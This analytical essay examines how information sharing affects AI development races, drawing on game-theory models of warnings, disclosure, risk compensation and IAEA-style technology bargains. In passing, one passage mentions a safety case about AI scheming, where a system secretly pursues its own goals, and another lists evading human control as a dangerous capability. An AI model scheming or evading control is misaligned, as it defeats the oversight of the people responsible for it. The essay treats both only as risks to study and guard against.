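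Suppose building the product takes four years on average with the old technology and one year with the new method, which takes 20 months to find. One firm has just found it, and the prize is so large that running costs hardly matter. If the firm patents the method, its rival can buy a licence or go back to the old technology, which gives it a 20 percent chance of winning. With a licence, each firm has a 50 percent chance, so the rival will pay up to 30 percent of the prize. The inventor then gets 80 percent of the prize on average, 50 percent in expected winnings and 30 percent in fees.

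If the inventor keeps the method secret, its rival goes on looking for something the inventor already has. The rival then has an 18.75 percent chance of winning, and the inventor has an 81.25 percent chance, so secrecy is slightly better for the inventor. The advantage comes entirely from the rival's wasted effort, since a rival that knew about the breakthrough would have switched to the old technology at once.

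This calculation assumes that the inventor can keep using its secret method even if the rival later finds and patents it, a protection Kim and Poggi call the prior-use defence. Running costs favour disclosure, because the race ends sooner when both firms use the faster method. At the rates above, their formula implies that if the defence always succeeds, disclosure is an equilibrium only when the prize is less than about 12 times the expected cost of building with the old technology. If the defence succeeds less than 89 percent of the time, disclosure is an equilibrium however large the prize is.

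Kim and Poggi's general result is that firms conceal their discoveries when both the prize and the protection are large enough. Developers who expect the first powerful AI to bring its owner enormous profits or power easily meet the first condition. If a developer can't patent a training method, it can't charge a fee for it and has even less reason to reveal it. Kim and Poggi treat this secrecy as a loss to society because it slows innovation, but their model doesn't include dangerous technologies.

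### Would a rival believe a warning?

Evidence of danger is different, because a developer may want its rival to have it. In the earlier payoff table, two developers each decide whether to halt or race. Suppose that the probability of disaster, p, is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1, and that only one developer, the sender, knows which. The rival's estimate is the average, 0.35. At that level of risk, the rival does better by racing whatever the sender does, so the sender races too. The sender then gets 20 if the risk is high and 45 if it is low.

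If the sender can prove that p is 0.6, a joint halt becomes possible, though not certain, and would raise the sender's payoff from 20 to 40. Unravelling then works as Milgrom described. A sender that knows the risk is high will prove it, so the rival can infer from silence that the risk is low. If both developers halt whenever they learn that the risk is high, the overall chance of disaster falls from 35 percent to 5 percent.

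Now suppose the sender can only *say* that the risk is high. The table shows the sender's payoff if the rival ignores the warning and if the rival believes it.

| | Risk is really 0.6 | Risk is really 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival ignores the warning, both race | 20 | 45 |
| Rival believes the warning and halts | 40 | 72 |
| Sender's gain from being believed | 20 | 27 |

A sender that knows the risk is low would issue the same warning, wait for its rival to halt, and then race alone for a payoff of 72. The rival expects this, so it learns nothing from the warning, keeps its estimate of 0.35, and races. An honest sender then gets a payoff of 20 and faces a 60 percent chance of disaster, although both developers would have preferred to halt if they had known the truth.

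Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that declarations of good intent inform others only if they reliably go together with good behaviour, which depends partly on how hard they are to fake. Rosenstock distinguishes easy signals, which a company can send without changing much of what it does, from demanding ones, which may be incompatible with staying competitive.

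A sender could not make its warning credible just by throwing money away. A liar would spend up to 27 to be believed by its rival, but an honest sender only up to 20, so any sum large enough to deter the liar would deter the honest sender too. A useful signal has to be worse for a liar than for an honest sender. Halting first, visibly and irreversibly, meets this condition. If the risk is really 0.1, a sender that halts gets at most 40, compared with 45 from a joint race, so it wouldn't halt. If the risk is really 0.6, halting raises the sender's payoff from 20 to 40, provided the rival infers that the risk is high and halts too. But if the rival races anyway, the sender gets only 4, so an honest developer would have to be fairly confident that its rival would make that inference and halt before trying this.

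The rival might also investigate a warning before deciding whether to halt, and catch a false one with some probability. A liar still loses nothing by lying, because if it is caught, both developers race and it still gets 45. The rival should halt only if it is at least 82 percent sure that the warning is true. Warnings that pass its checks are that reliable only if the checks catch at least 78 percent of false ones. With weaker checks, even an honest warning has no effect. A penalty could deter lying directly, but it would have to reduce the liar's payoff by more than 27 on average.

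### A model of early warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two competing laboratories that each have a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Evidence of an imminent danger may not lead them to act together, because each can suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down.

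The paper calls one result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system stays in its old state after conditions have changed. Each laboratory sets too high a risk threshold for acting because it fears losing its place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated action.

The payoff table describes a simpler game, but it roughly shows how this could happen. Halting together is better for both developers at any p above 0.2, but a developer that is only 50 percent confident its rival will halt should race unless p is above two thirds. If each expects the other to have a high threshold, each has a reason to keep its own high, and a warning that p is 0.6 won't change what either does, even if both believe it.

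The paper's other main result is that selective disclosure can undermine trust in the evidence laboratories share. A sincerely worried laboratory might share only its most alarming evidence, hoping to make its rival take the danger seriously.

A laboratory that reports only its most frightening test result can make a halt less likely. In a hypothetical case, a test gives an alarm half the time if the system is dangerous and 5 percent of the time if it is not. If the laboratory announces one test in advance and the test gives an alarm, a rival that began with even odds should now be 91 percent sure of danger. If the laboratory instead runs 20 independent tests and reports one alarm without mentioning the rest, the rival should be only 61 percent sure, because 20 tests of a harmless system produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time. With p at 0.6 for a dangerous system and 0.1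 for a harmless one, the average risk is 0.55 after the announced test and 0.40 after the selected one. In the payoff table, a joint halt is an equilibrium at 0.55 but not at 0.40.

The remedy in the paper is demanding: for a warning to have the most credibility, the rival must be close to verifying the evidence for itself. This seems right, and it implies that warnings work best between developers at similar levels. A developer two years behind has no comparable system to test, so it would have to take the leader's word or get access to the leader's model. The leader may be reluctant to give that access to the very competitor it wants to convince. The paper also assesses how easily developers could manipulate current early warning systems, and offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about AI scheming. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system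 is safe enough, and scheming means that an AI system secretly pursues its own goals.)

An accident that everyone can see needs no verification, but it might not make developers more likely to halt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited accident that raises everyone's estimate of the danger. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, the accident has little effect unless it also changes the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. It can speed up the race if developers rate their own prospects above their rivals'. The payoff table gives more reason for hope because a developer in a joint halt keeps 40. If halting meant losing nearly everything, proof of danger would give a developer little reason to halt. Much of the disagreement about warning shots therefore depends on what developers think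 they would have left after stopping.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

A developer that would like to warn its rival may still refuse to show its evidence if the evidence also reveals something the rival could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division of the territory without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong. A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength through an inspection and get a better offer, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without an inspection, Country 1 would have to guess, and it will not attack the weak point on a guess because it would lose more by guessing wrong than it would gain by guessing right. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it then makes an offer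 that a strong Country 2 rejects, and they fight.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a commitment device that examines the other player's device before revealing anything. If the other device is committed to disclosing in return and playing its part in an agreed outcome, the two exchange information and carry out the agreement. If not, the first device reveals nothing and follows a plan to punish the other player. Country 2 could then open its bases to Country 1 if Country 1 had bound itself not to attack the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it.

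These devices would be useful to AI developers because they can link the developers' actions as well as their information. At p = 0.4 in the payoff table, proof of danger alone doesn't help, because each developer prefers to race whatever the other does. With these devices, each could commit to halting only if the other was committed too, and each would get a payoff of 40 instead of 30.

It is hard to build a device that commits a player to disclosing private information only if the other player does the same. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a version in which computer programs simulate each other. If each program waited to see what the other would do, neither would ever finish, so each has a small probability of cooperating without checking, which makes it slightly exploitable. A player also has to show that the program it has shared really controls its behaviour, and the program itself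 may give away the private information. They suggest, among other options, putting copies of the two players' AI agents in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and pass out only what the devices have agreed to reveal. *NDAI Agreements* proposes something similar for the sale of inventions, with AI agents bargaining inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that outsiders cannot read.

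A sealed box could let a developer prove that its model passed or failed a test without handing over the model. It couldn't establish whether the test was a good measure of danger, which rivals often disagree about. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton judged that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires. They present the theorem as an ideal standard for cooperation without a trusted third party.

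### Could an intermediary help?

A trusted third party makes some of this easier. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for disclosing capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a software flaw often report it privately so that others can fix it before it becomes public.

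In their scheme, finders, who may be developers or independent researchers, report a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator passes important reports to defenders, which include government agencies and companies able to prepare for the threat. In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government works with AI developers to use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure.

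An intermediary of this kind deals well with leakage because a developer can give it a list of security flaws without showing the list to competitors. It could also do much of the checking that rivals can't. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute so that agencies can run tests or audit those that companies run. If the intermediary specified the tests in advance and required every result, developers could no longer report only the most flattering or most alarming ones, and nobody would have to wonder whether a developer that disclosed no problems had tested for them.

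Voluntary reporting would solve less of the problem. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that finders have several disincentives to report to government. They also warn that if definitions are unclear, a company that fears punishment for silence may report everything and flood the coordinator, while one that doubts its legal protection may report too little. The scheme also built on reporting requirements that it can no longer rely on, because President Trump revoked the executive order containing them in January 2025.

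The larger limitation is that O'Brien and colleagues designed the scheme to give defenders time to prepare, not to convince a competing laboratory that both should halt. A coordinator could also help persuade rivals. It might publish its conclusion, such as "this capability is more dangerous than developers assumed", while keeping the evidence confidential. Or it might hold each laboratory's evidence until the other had deposited its own, a crude version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure.

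Rivals would then have to trust the coordinator instead of each other. In the payoff example, that means believing that it lets through no more than about one false warning in five. But a coordinator known to favour slowing AI down has the same motive to exaggerate as a competitor, and one that wants its own country to win has a motive to keep quiet. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* deals only with US companies, US law and the US government, so it leaves out rivalry between countries, where trust is hardest to establish. A Chinese developer has little more reason to believe a warning from a US agency than one from a US company, unless it can repeat the test itself.

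## Does sharing research findings slow a race or speed it up?

Unlike a warning, a research finding changes what a rival can do as well as what it believes about the danger. Publishing safety findings and keeping capability findings secret may not be the best policy, because a developer with better safety techniques may take more risks. Sharing capability findings would help a rival catch up, but a developer that has to share them may have less reason to hurry.

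### How developers use better safety techniques

People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, such as driving faster with a seat belt on, which economists call *risk compensation*. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, provide a tool for exploring this effect in AI races. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the tool with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values, and tell every relevant company and government about it. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because each company has used the breakthrough to take more risks and build more capable systems to outcompete its rivals.

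Risk compensation can happen even without a rival. Suppose a developer chooses a capability level C. Success is worth C to the developer, and the chance of disaster is C/S, where S measures how good its safety techniques are. At S = 10, its expected payoff is C(1 − C/10), which is highest at C = 5, so the risk is 50 percent. A new technique then doubles S to 20. The table shows what happens in this case and two variations.

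| | Risk before | Risk after, if capability stayed the same | Risk after the developer responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on capability | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Capability cannot exceed 6 | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| No limit, but the developer also has existing business worth 4, which a disaster would destroy | 30% | 15% | 40% |

With no limit, the developer doubles its capability and the whole safety gain disappears. If it can't go above 6, only a fifth of the gain disappears. Modeling Cooperation describes a similar limit, a *performance boundary* beyond which higher performance is prohibitively expensive. Companies already at the boundary can't use better safety techniques to go faster, so those techniques always reduce the risk. Safety findings may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, because reckless developers are already going as fast as they can. More cautious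 developers have room to speed up, so small safety improvements may not reduce their risk at all.

In the last row, the technique makes a disaster more likely, because the developer was holding back to protect its existing business and now has less reason to. Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk is highly unlikely to increase in practice, because in the trade-off model an increase requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. The increase in the example doesn't depend on any rule for deciding who wins, but it does require a technique that halves the risk at every level of capability. A technique that protected only the modest systems the developer already planned to release would give it much less reason to build something more powerful.

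A safety finding may also produce no offset at all. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, two developers who know they are equally capable each choose a safety level of 2/(em), where e is enmity and m is decisiveness. If a finding halves the performance a developer gives up for each unit of safety, the same calculation gives 4/(em). At e = 0.9 and m = 6, safety rises from 0.37 to 0.74. With the finding, cutting a unit of safety gains half as much competitive advantage, so each developer gives up as much performance as before and gets twice the safety. Whether a safety finding reduces risk therefore depends on whether it mainly reduces the performance lost to caution or mainly makes high capability less dangerous.

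### What a month of delay is worth

Gan uses a model to compare the effects of safety and capability findings. In the model, three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

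A disaster at any developer destroys what all three would have earned. If there is no disaster, each gets a business worth B, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership, worth 3B. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning this prize over a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by about 2.5.

Slower development gives safety researchers more time, and a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. But delay also adds months spent with systems that are already dangerous. Gan combines these effects in the *value of a month*, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers cumulative hazard. A value of 1 percent means that cumulative hazard falls by 0.01. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, the value would be negative, and nobody in the model would have a reason to slow down.

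A developer accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is above a threshold. To find this threshold, first suppose that one of three equally advanced developers arrives a month later than planned. Waiting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, because Gan assumes a discount rate of 3 percent a year. Its chance of winning the prize, which was one third, also falls by about 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3B, this lowers its expected payoff of 2B by 0.05B, or 2.5 percent. In total, the month of delay reduces its expected payoff by 2.75 percent.

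The developer's own work produces only a third of the industry's hazard, so by slowing down alone it gets only a third of the value of a month. That value must then be at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, for the delay to be worthwhile. With N developers, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the sensitivity of the contest to a month's head start (0.075 here), and π is the prize's share of everything the developers could earn (one half here).

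If arriving early did not affect who won the prize, a developer that delayed by a month would lose only the 0.25 percent from waiting. It would still get only a third of the benefit, so the hurdle would be 0.75 percent. A common rule that slowed all three developers equally would lower the hurdle to 0.25 percent, because no developer would fall behind and all three would get the full value of the month.

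| | Hurdle for a month of delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the race | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Competition for the prize and the hazard that developers don't count make each other worse. If each developer counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the hurdle would be 2.75 percent and the risk 33 percent. Removing only the competition would lower the risk to 12 percent. A racing developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so every reason to hurry, including the prize, weighs three times as much relative to that hazard.

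Gan's model also gives an estimate of risk compensation. If shared findings make safety research 25 percent more productive, developers raise the share of computing power they devote to research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 66 percent. The risk would have fallen to 63 percent if they had kept the same pace, so speeding up cancels about 26 percent of the safety gain. It cancels 34 percent if safety research becomes 50 percent more productive, but only about 29 percent if it becomes twice as productive, because developers then reach the model's limit of 95 percent of computing power and can't speed up any further. The risk still falls substantially in all three cases, so in this model safety findings are worth sharing.

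### Why complete publication could slow a race

Gan assumes that if every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings, all three advance together at a speed that depends on the average of their research shares. This changes both parts of the calculation.

When developers share findings, a developer's extra research makes it and its rivals arrive earlier by the same amount. Its chance of winning the prize stays at one third, so it no longer gets the 2.5 percent reward for gaining a month.

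Sharing findings also makes each developer take more of the hazard into account. When findings are private, a developer can arrive a month earlier by speeding up only its own programme, which raises the hazard by a third of the value of a month. The other two developers face this extra danger too and get nothing in return. When findings are public, a developer can arrive a month earlier only if all three do, which raises the hazard by the full value of a month. It therefore weighs that full value against the 0.25 percent loss from waiting, as the developers would under a common rule. In Gan's calibration, average research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power and the risk falls to 6 percent, even though nobody has imposed a speed limit.

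This contradicts the usual worry that publishing capability findings will speed up a race, but it holds only if developers have no other way to get ahead. Gan describes three ways real publication falls short. A delay before publication gives a developer a temporary head start, research kept private gives it a lasting one, and foreign rivals can use the findings without publishing their own. A six-month head start would multiply a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6.

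The result can still hold if developers publish slightly less than everything. If a tenth of the reward for a head start survived and developers still counted all the hazard, the hurdle would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 percent, which is below the 0.75 percent at which the risk is 12 percent. But a developer that kept its most important findings private would restore much more of the contest than that.

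Publishing research also can't remove differences in computing power, which Gan's model leaves out. In a real race, the developer with the largest data centres might be the first to turn public knowledge into the best system, which would give it a reason to hurry. Developers might have to share trained models or computing power, as well as research, to end the race completely.

Gan also assumes that pooling research does not make it more productive, so in the model three developers that pool everything advance no faster than one developer with the same research share. Real developers that pooled their research would avoid repeating each other's work and could build on each other's ideas. They might respond by doing less research, as the model's incentives suggest they should. But if a contest remained and they didn't slow down, pooling could speed up the race.

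### How much depends on the chosen numbers

Gan presents the calibration as a scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. The 18-month race and 75 percent chance of disaster come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumes that racing developers use half their computing power for capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 8.3 percent hurdle follows from this assumption, so it isn't evidence that commercial competition is that strong.

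If the race carries a 25 percent risk instead, the hurdle for racing developers falls to 1.7 percent, and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest also matters less. Removing it first, while the uncounted hazard remains, closes 69 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 91 percent in the original scenario. If the race carries a risk below about 11.8 percent, no contest strength makes developers choose a research share of 50 percent, because discounting and the uncounted hazard alone push them past that share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't for a race at full speed, so they don't rule out the higher figures, but someone could reasonably reject the calibration because of them.

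The extreme slowdown also depends on the model's assumption that developers care only about what they have at the end of the race, so selling better products along the way has no value to them. A real company that used only 0.06 percent of its computing power for capability research would worry about its revenue long before 69 months had passed.

### When openness tightens the race

Partial publication may have the opposite effect from complete publication if, as Bostrom fears, it leaves the leader with rivals so close that it cannot pause. Suppose a safety method needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished. A leader with a year's advantage could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's advantage could not. If there are enough close rivals, at least one is likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The same pressure discourages safety methods that reduce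 performance, such as one that makes a system run a hundred times slower.

Suppose published findings let a fourth developer join the race, but developers keep enough private that the race continues. In Gan's figures, the hurdle then rises from 8.3 to 10.6 percent, research reaches the 95 percent limit, and the risk rises from 75 to 81 percent. The risk rises entirely because development is faster, since Gan holds the hazard at any given speed constant when adding developers. Publishing some findings could therefore make a race more dangerous, even if publishing everything would make it much safer.

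More capable systems may also be harder to make safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. The chance of winning depends only on relative performance, so a finding that doubles every developer's performance does not change who is likely to win. But if a developer's odds of avoiding disaster are inversely proportional to its performance, the finding halves those odds. A developer with odds of 9 to 1, or a 10 percent risk of disaster, would then have odds of 4.5 to 1, or a risk of about 18 percent, unless it put more into safety.

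Some findings make all computing more efficient, including the computing used for safety research, so they have the same effect as cheaper computing. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes identical developers less safe only if, when they increase safety and performance spending together, the extra performance makes safety harder to achieve by more than the extra safety spending can offset. They don't estimate whether this condition holds for AI.

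Bostrom and Gan also differ on timing. Bostrom suggests that openness may do little harm while advanced AI is still far off, because the findings would have spread anyway before the final stage. A developer could therefore publish early and become secretive later. Gan's mechanism, however, requires openness in the final stage, because developers who expect secrecy then still expect someone to get ahead, and so still have a reason to race. Bostrom recognises a version of this problem, noting that a policy of openness that developers can reverse isn't a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. A credible commitment would reduce what developers lose by coming second, giving them less reason to put speed before safety.

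Openness would also leave developers some commercial reasons to do research. Bostrom observes that copying an idea takes time, so its inventor has a brief advantage even after publishing it. A company might also profit because the idea makes something it owns more valuable, as when a new mining technique opens up a mining company's own deposits. Other companies do original research to keep their skills up to date, or let researchers publish in order to recruit them. These incentives would make developers faster than those in Gan's model, even if they followed a publication rule perfectly.

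### Could developers agree to share only safety findings?

Academic scientists face a similar conflict between sharing and winning. The first team to make a discovery gets the credit, so each team has a reason to hide its progress. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, argues that a rule requiring everyone to share may still benefit all scientists and be fair to them, and that they might all agree to it. If sharing makes every team more likely to succeed without changing who is likely to be first, nobody has a reason to object. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the norm of sharing scientific knowledge.)

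This argument is weak for findings about AI capabilities, because a leader usually gives away more than it receives and so becomes less likely to win. Sharing safety findings need not have this effect, so a pact limited to them is easier to justify.

Consider two developers, each with a one-half chance of winning and an 80 percent chance of using the technology safely if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to its rival, so each developer's expected payoff is 0.6. Each then finds a different safety technique that would raise the other's chance of using the technology safely to 90 percent. If they exchange techniques, each expects 0.675. A developer that gives its technique away and gets nothing back still expects 0.625, because it benefits if its rival wins safely. If a rival's safe win were worth nothing to it, the developer would still gain from an exchange but not from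 giving its technique away.

Risk compensation could undo this. If both developers use the techniques entirely to go faster, their chances of winning and their 80 percent safety are the same as before, and each again expects a payoff of 0.6. If one developer gives its technique away and only the rival speeds up, raising the rival's chance of winning to 55 percent, the first developer's payoff falls to 0.58. A developer that expects this would rather keep its technique secret. The pact therefore works best for techniques that a rival can't easily use to go faster.

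Scientists may not need a pact to make them share. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, disagrees with Strevens on this point and shows that credit can give individual scientists enough reason to publish. AI developers have less reason to publish capability findings if most of the profit goes to whoever completes the final steps, since credit for earlier steps is then worth little. Developers have a different motive for sharing safety findings, which is to avoid a disaster caused by somebody else.

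It may be hard to decide which findings the pact covers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, makes systems more reliable but may also make companies willing to release more capable ones. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. That claim is too strong if developers respond to safer technology by racing faster. A developer could also keep a valuable technique to itself by classifying it as a capability finding.

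## Can a leader trade technology for a rival's restraint?

A developer that shares its findings, whether with one partner or all its rivals, gets at most other findings in return. It could instead ask a rival for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain between two states in which the leader keeps sharing some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a project close to success, and to assist it, would require more of the laggard, which would provide both the restraint and the help.

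The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and no later version seems to have appeared. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe returned to the subject four months later with a different model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022).

### How the bargain works

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts with a few more than the laggard. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which subtracts 1 from its payoff. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν and causes a failure, such as an accident, with probability φ. A failure subtracts λ from *both* states' payoffs. The leader then decides how many of its discoveries to share. Shared discoveries carry no risk of failure for the laggard, because the leader has already tested them.

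A discovery provides benefits in every later period. If only the leader has it, it is worth α a period to the leader and nothing to the laggard. If the leader shares it, each state gets α/2 a period, so the leader loses α/2 a period by sharing.

Each discovery that takes the leading state further than anyone has been before has probability θ of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The state that gets there first gains τ in every later period, the other loses κ, and the race ends. Neither state knows how many discoveries remain.

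Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, except the one that wins the race, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends permanently and both go back to doing whatever research is worthwhile for them without a deal.

Under this bargain, the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Since only one state is testing new technology, the expected number of failures per period is half what it would be if both were racing. But the leader keeps developing at full speed, so the danger from its own work remains. The failures in this model are also repeated losses that both states survive, whereas a disaster in most of the other models ends everything.

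### A case in numbers

Stafford and Trager work through a case in which ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4. Each state that does research causes failures that reduce each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period, and a payoff in the next period is worth 95 percent of the same payoff now. At these values, the deal lasts 25 periods and gives the laggard nine discoveries on average, after which the laggard is certain to lose the race.

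The table shows what each state would do, along with the laggard's chance of winning an open race, which follows from the model's probabilities.

| Laggard's starting position | Its chance of winning an open race | Would the laggard accept the deal? | Would the leader keep sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery behind | 35% | No | Yes |
| 2 discoveries behind | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries behind | 17% | Yes | No |

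A laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to stop competing in exchange for the leader's technology. A laggard three behind would accept the deal, but it is too small a threat for the leader to keep sharing. In this case, the bargain works only at a gap of two, which Stafford and Trager call the *Goldilocks effect*. With other parameter values, it can work at several gap sizes.

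To see why the leader stops sharing, suppose the laggard is so far behind that it can never catch up. By withholding a discovery, the leader gains 0.45 a period. The laggard then starts doing research, and its failures reduce the leader's payoff by 0.25 a period. Both effects last, on average, until the race ends, so the leader does better by withholding. Only the risk of losing the race could lead it to share, and here there is no such risk.

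This is also why the deal needs high stakes. If the harm from losing the race is 1 per period instead of 4, then whatever the gap between them, the laggard would accept the deal but the leader would refuse to share. Greater harm from losing makes both sides keener to win, but it also makes an agreement possible, because the leader will then share technology to remove even a fairly small chance of losing.

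### When a wide gap is enough

The gap can't be too wide in this case because each discovery is so valuable. If discoveries are worth less, a wide gap makes a race easier to avoid. With the other values unchanged, a laggard that can't win drops out if each discovery is worth less than about 0.33 a period, even if the leader gives it nothing. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, it would do research if left alone, but the leader prefers sharing to suffering the laggard's failures, so a deal holds however wide the gap is. Above 0.5, the leader won't share with a laggard that can't win, and a deal is possible only at a moderate gap. If discoveries are valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap, because both states are too tempted to break it.

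Stafford and Trager prove that a wide gap prevents a race only when discoveries are worth less than a threshold. They establish the Goldilocks effect partly by numerical computation, and say it arises when discoveries are frequent, each one brings a moderate benefit, any one is unlikely to be transformative, and the stakes are high.

### Why not just pay the rival?

A leader would have trouble buying a laggard's restraint with money, even though money seems safer to hand over than technology. A single large payment doesn't work because the laggard could take the money and keep racing, and no court would stop it. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard doesn't, so the gap grows. Eventually the laggard may be so far behind that it wouldn't race even if the payments stopped, and the leader then has no reason to continue them.

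Suppose a laggard would give up once it was five discoveries behind, and it is now four behind. The leader needs only one more discovery before it can safely stop the technology transfers. At ν = 0.4 this takes 2.5 periods on average, so the laggard may do better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee this, so it stops the transfers when the gap is three. The laggard can foresee that too, and the same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so they never make the deal. If discoveries were much rarer, with ν at 0.01, the transfers would continue for another 100 periods on average, and the laggard might be content to keep receiving them.

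Sharing technology avoids this because the gap stays constant. The laggard can resume the race as easily in the twentieth period as in the first, so the leader still has the same reason to keep its side of the deal. Stafford and Trager find that sharing can succeed where payments fail when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

They also find cases where only payments work. Payments have one clear safety advantage. If something unexpected breaks the agreement, a laggard that has fallen far behind is less likely to rejoin the race, whereas the breakdown of a sharing deal always leaves the leader with a capable rival.

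### When one side can't see what the other is doing

So far each state can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption for one side at a time.

In the first extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries. Using its own discoveries would expose it, as would a failure. For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader expects this and refuses to share. But if transformative AI is many periods away, or failures are likely or costly, the laggard does better to stay honest, even though the leader can't check. It already gets new technology for free, and secret research would cost it money for a small chance of winning.

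In the second extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so it can't demand a share of each one. Instead, the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals, and a missed delivery ends the deal. An honest leader might miss a delivery through bad luck. For example, a leader that starts two discoveries ahead and owes one every three periods will have nothing to hand over at the third delivery if it makes no discoveries in nine periods, which has a probability of about 1 percent. The gap can also widen over time, making the leader less willing to share. A deal is still possible if the frequency and value of discoveries are both moderate and the chance that any one of them is transformative is low.

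Neither extension covers two states that cannot see each other's actions, which is closer to the position of rival governments with secret programmes.

### The nuclear precedent

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of countries with nuclear weapons might soon grow enormously, but only nine have them today. Stafford and Trager attribute this limited spread partly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they interpret as a bargain of the kind they model.

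By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should forbid transfers of nuclear weapons technology to countries without nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected to being permanently divided from the countries that had them. Some were close laggards, which American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the final text commits its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

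Stafford and Trager discuss the historian Dane Swango's objection that this wasn't really a trade. The United States did not consider itself committed to helping countries that joined, and it was willing to help some that stayed out. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to winning over countries that would have to forgo weapons. Their answer seems fair, since a promise can persuade the country that receives it regardless of what the country making it privately intends.

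A more serious objection is that civilian nuclear help spreads the ability to build weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists made proliferation more likely.

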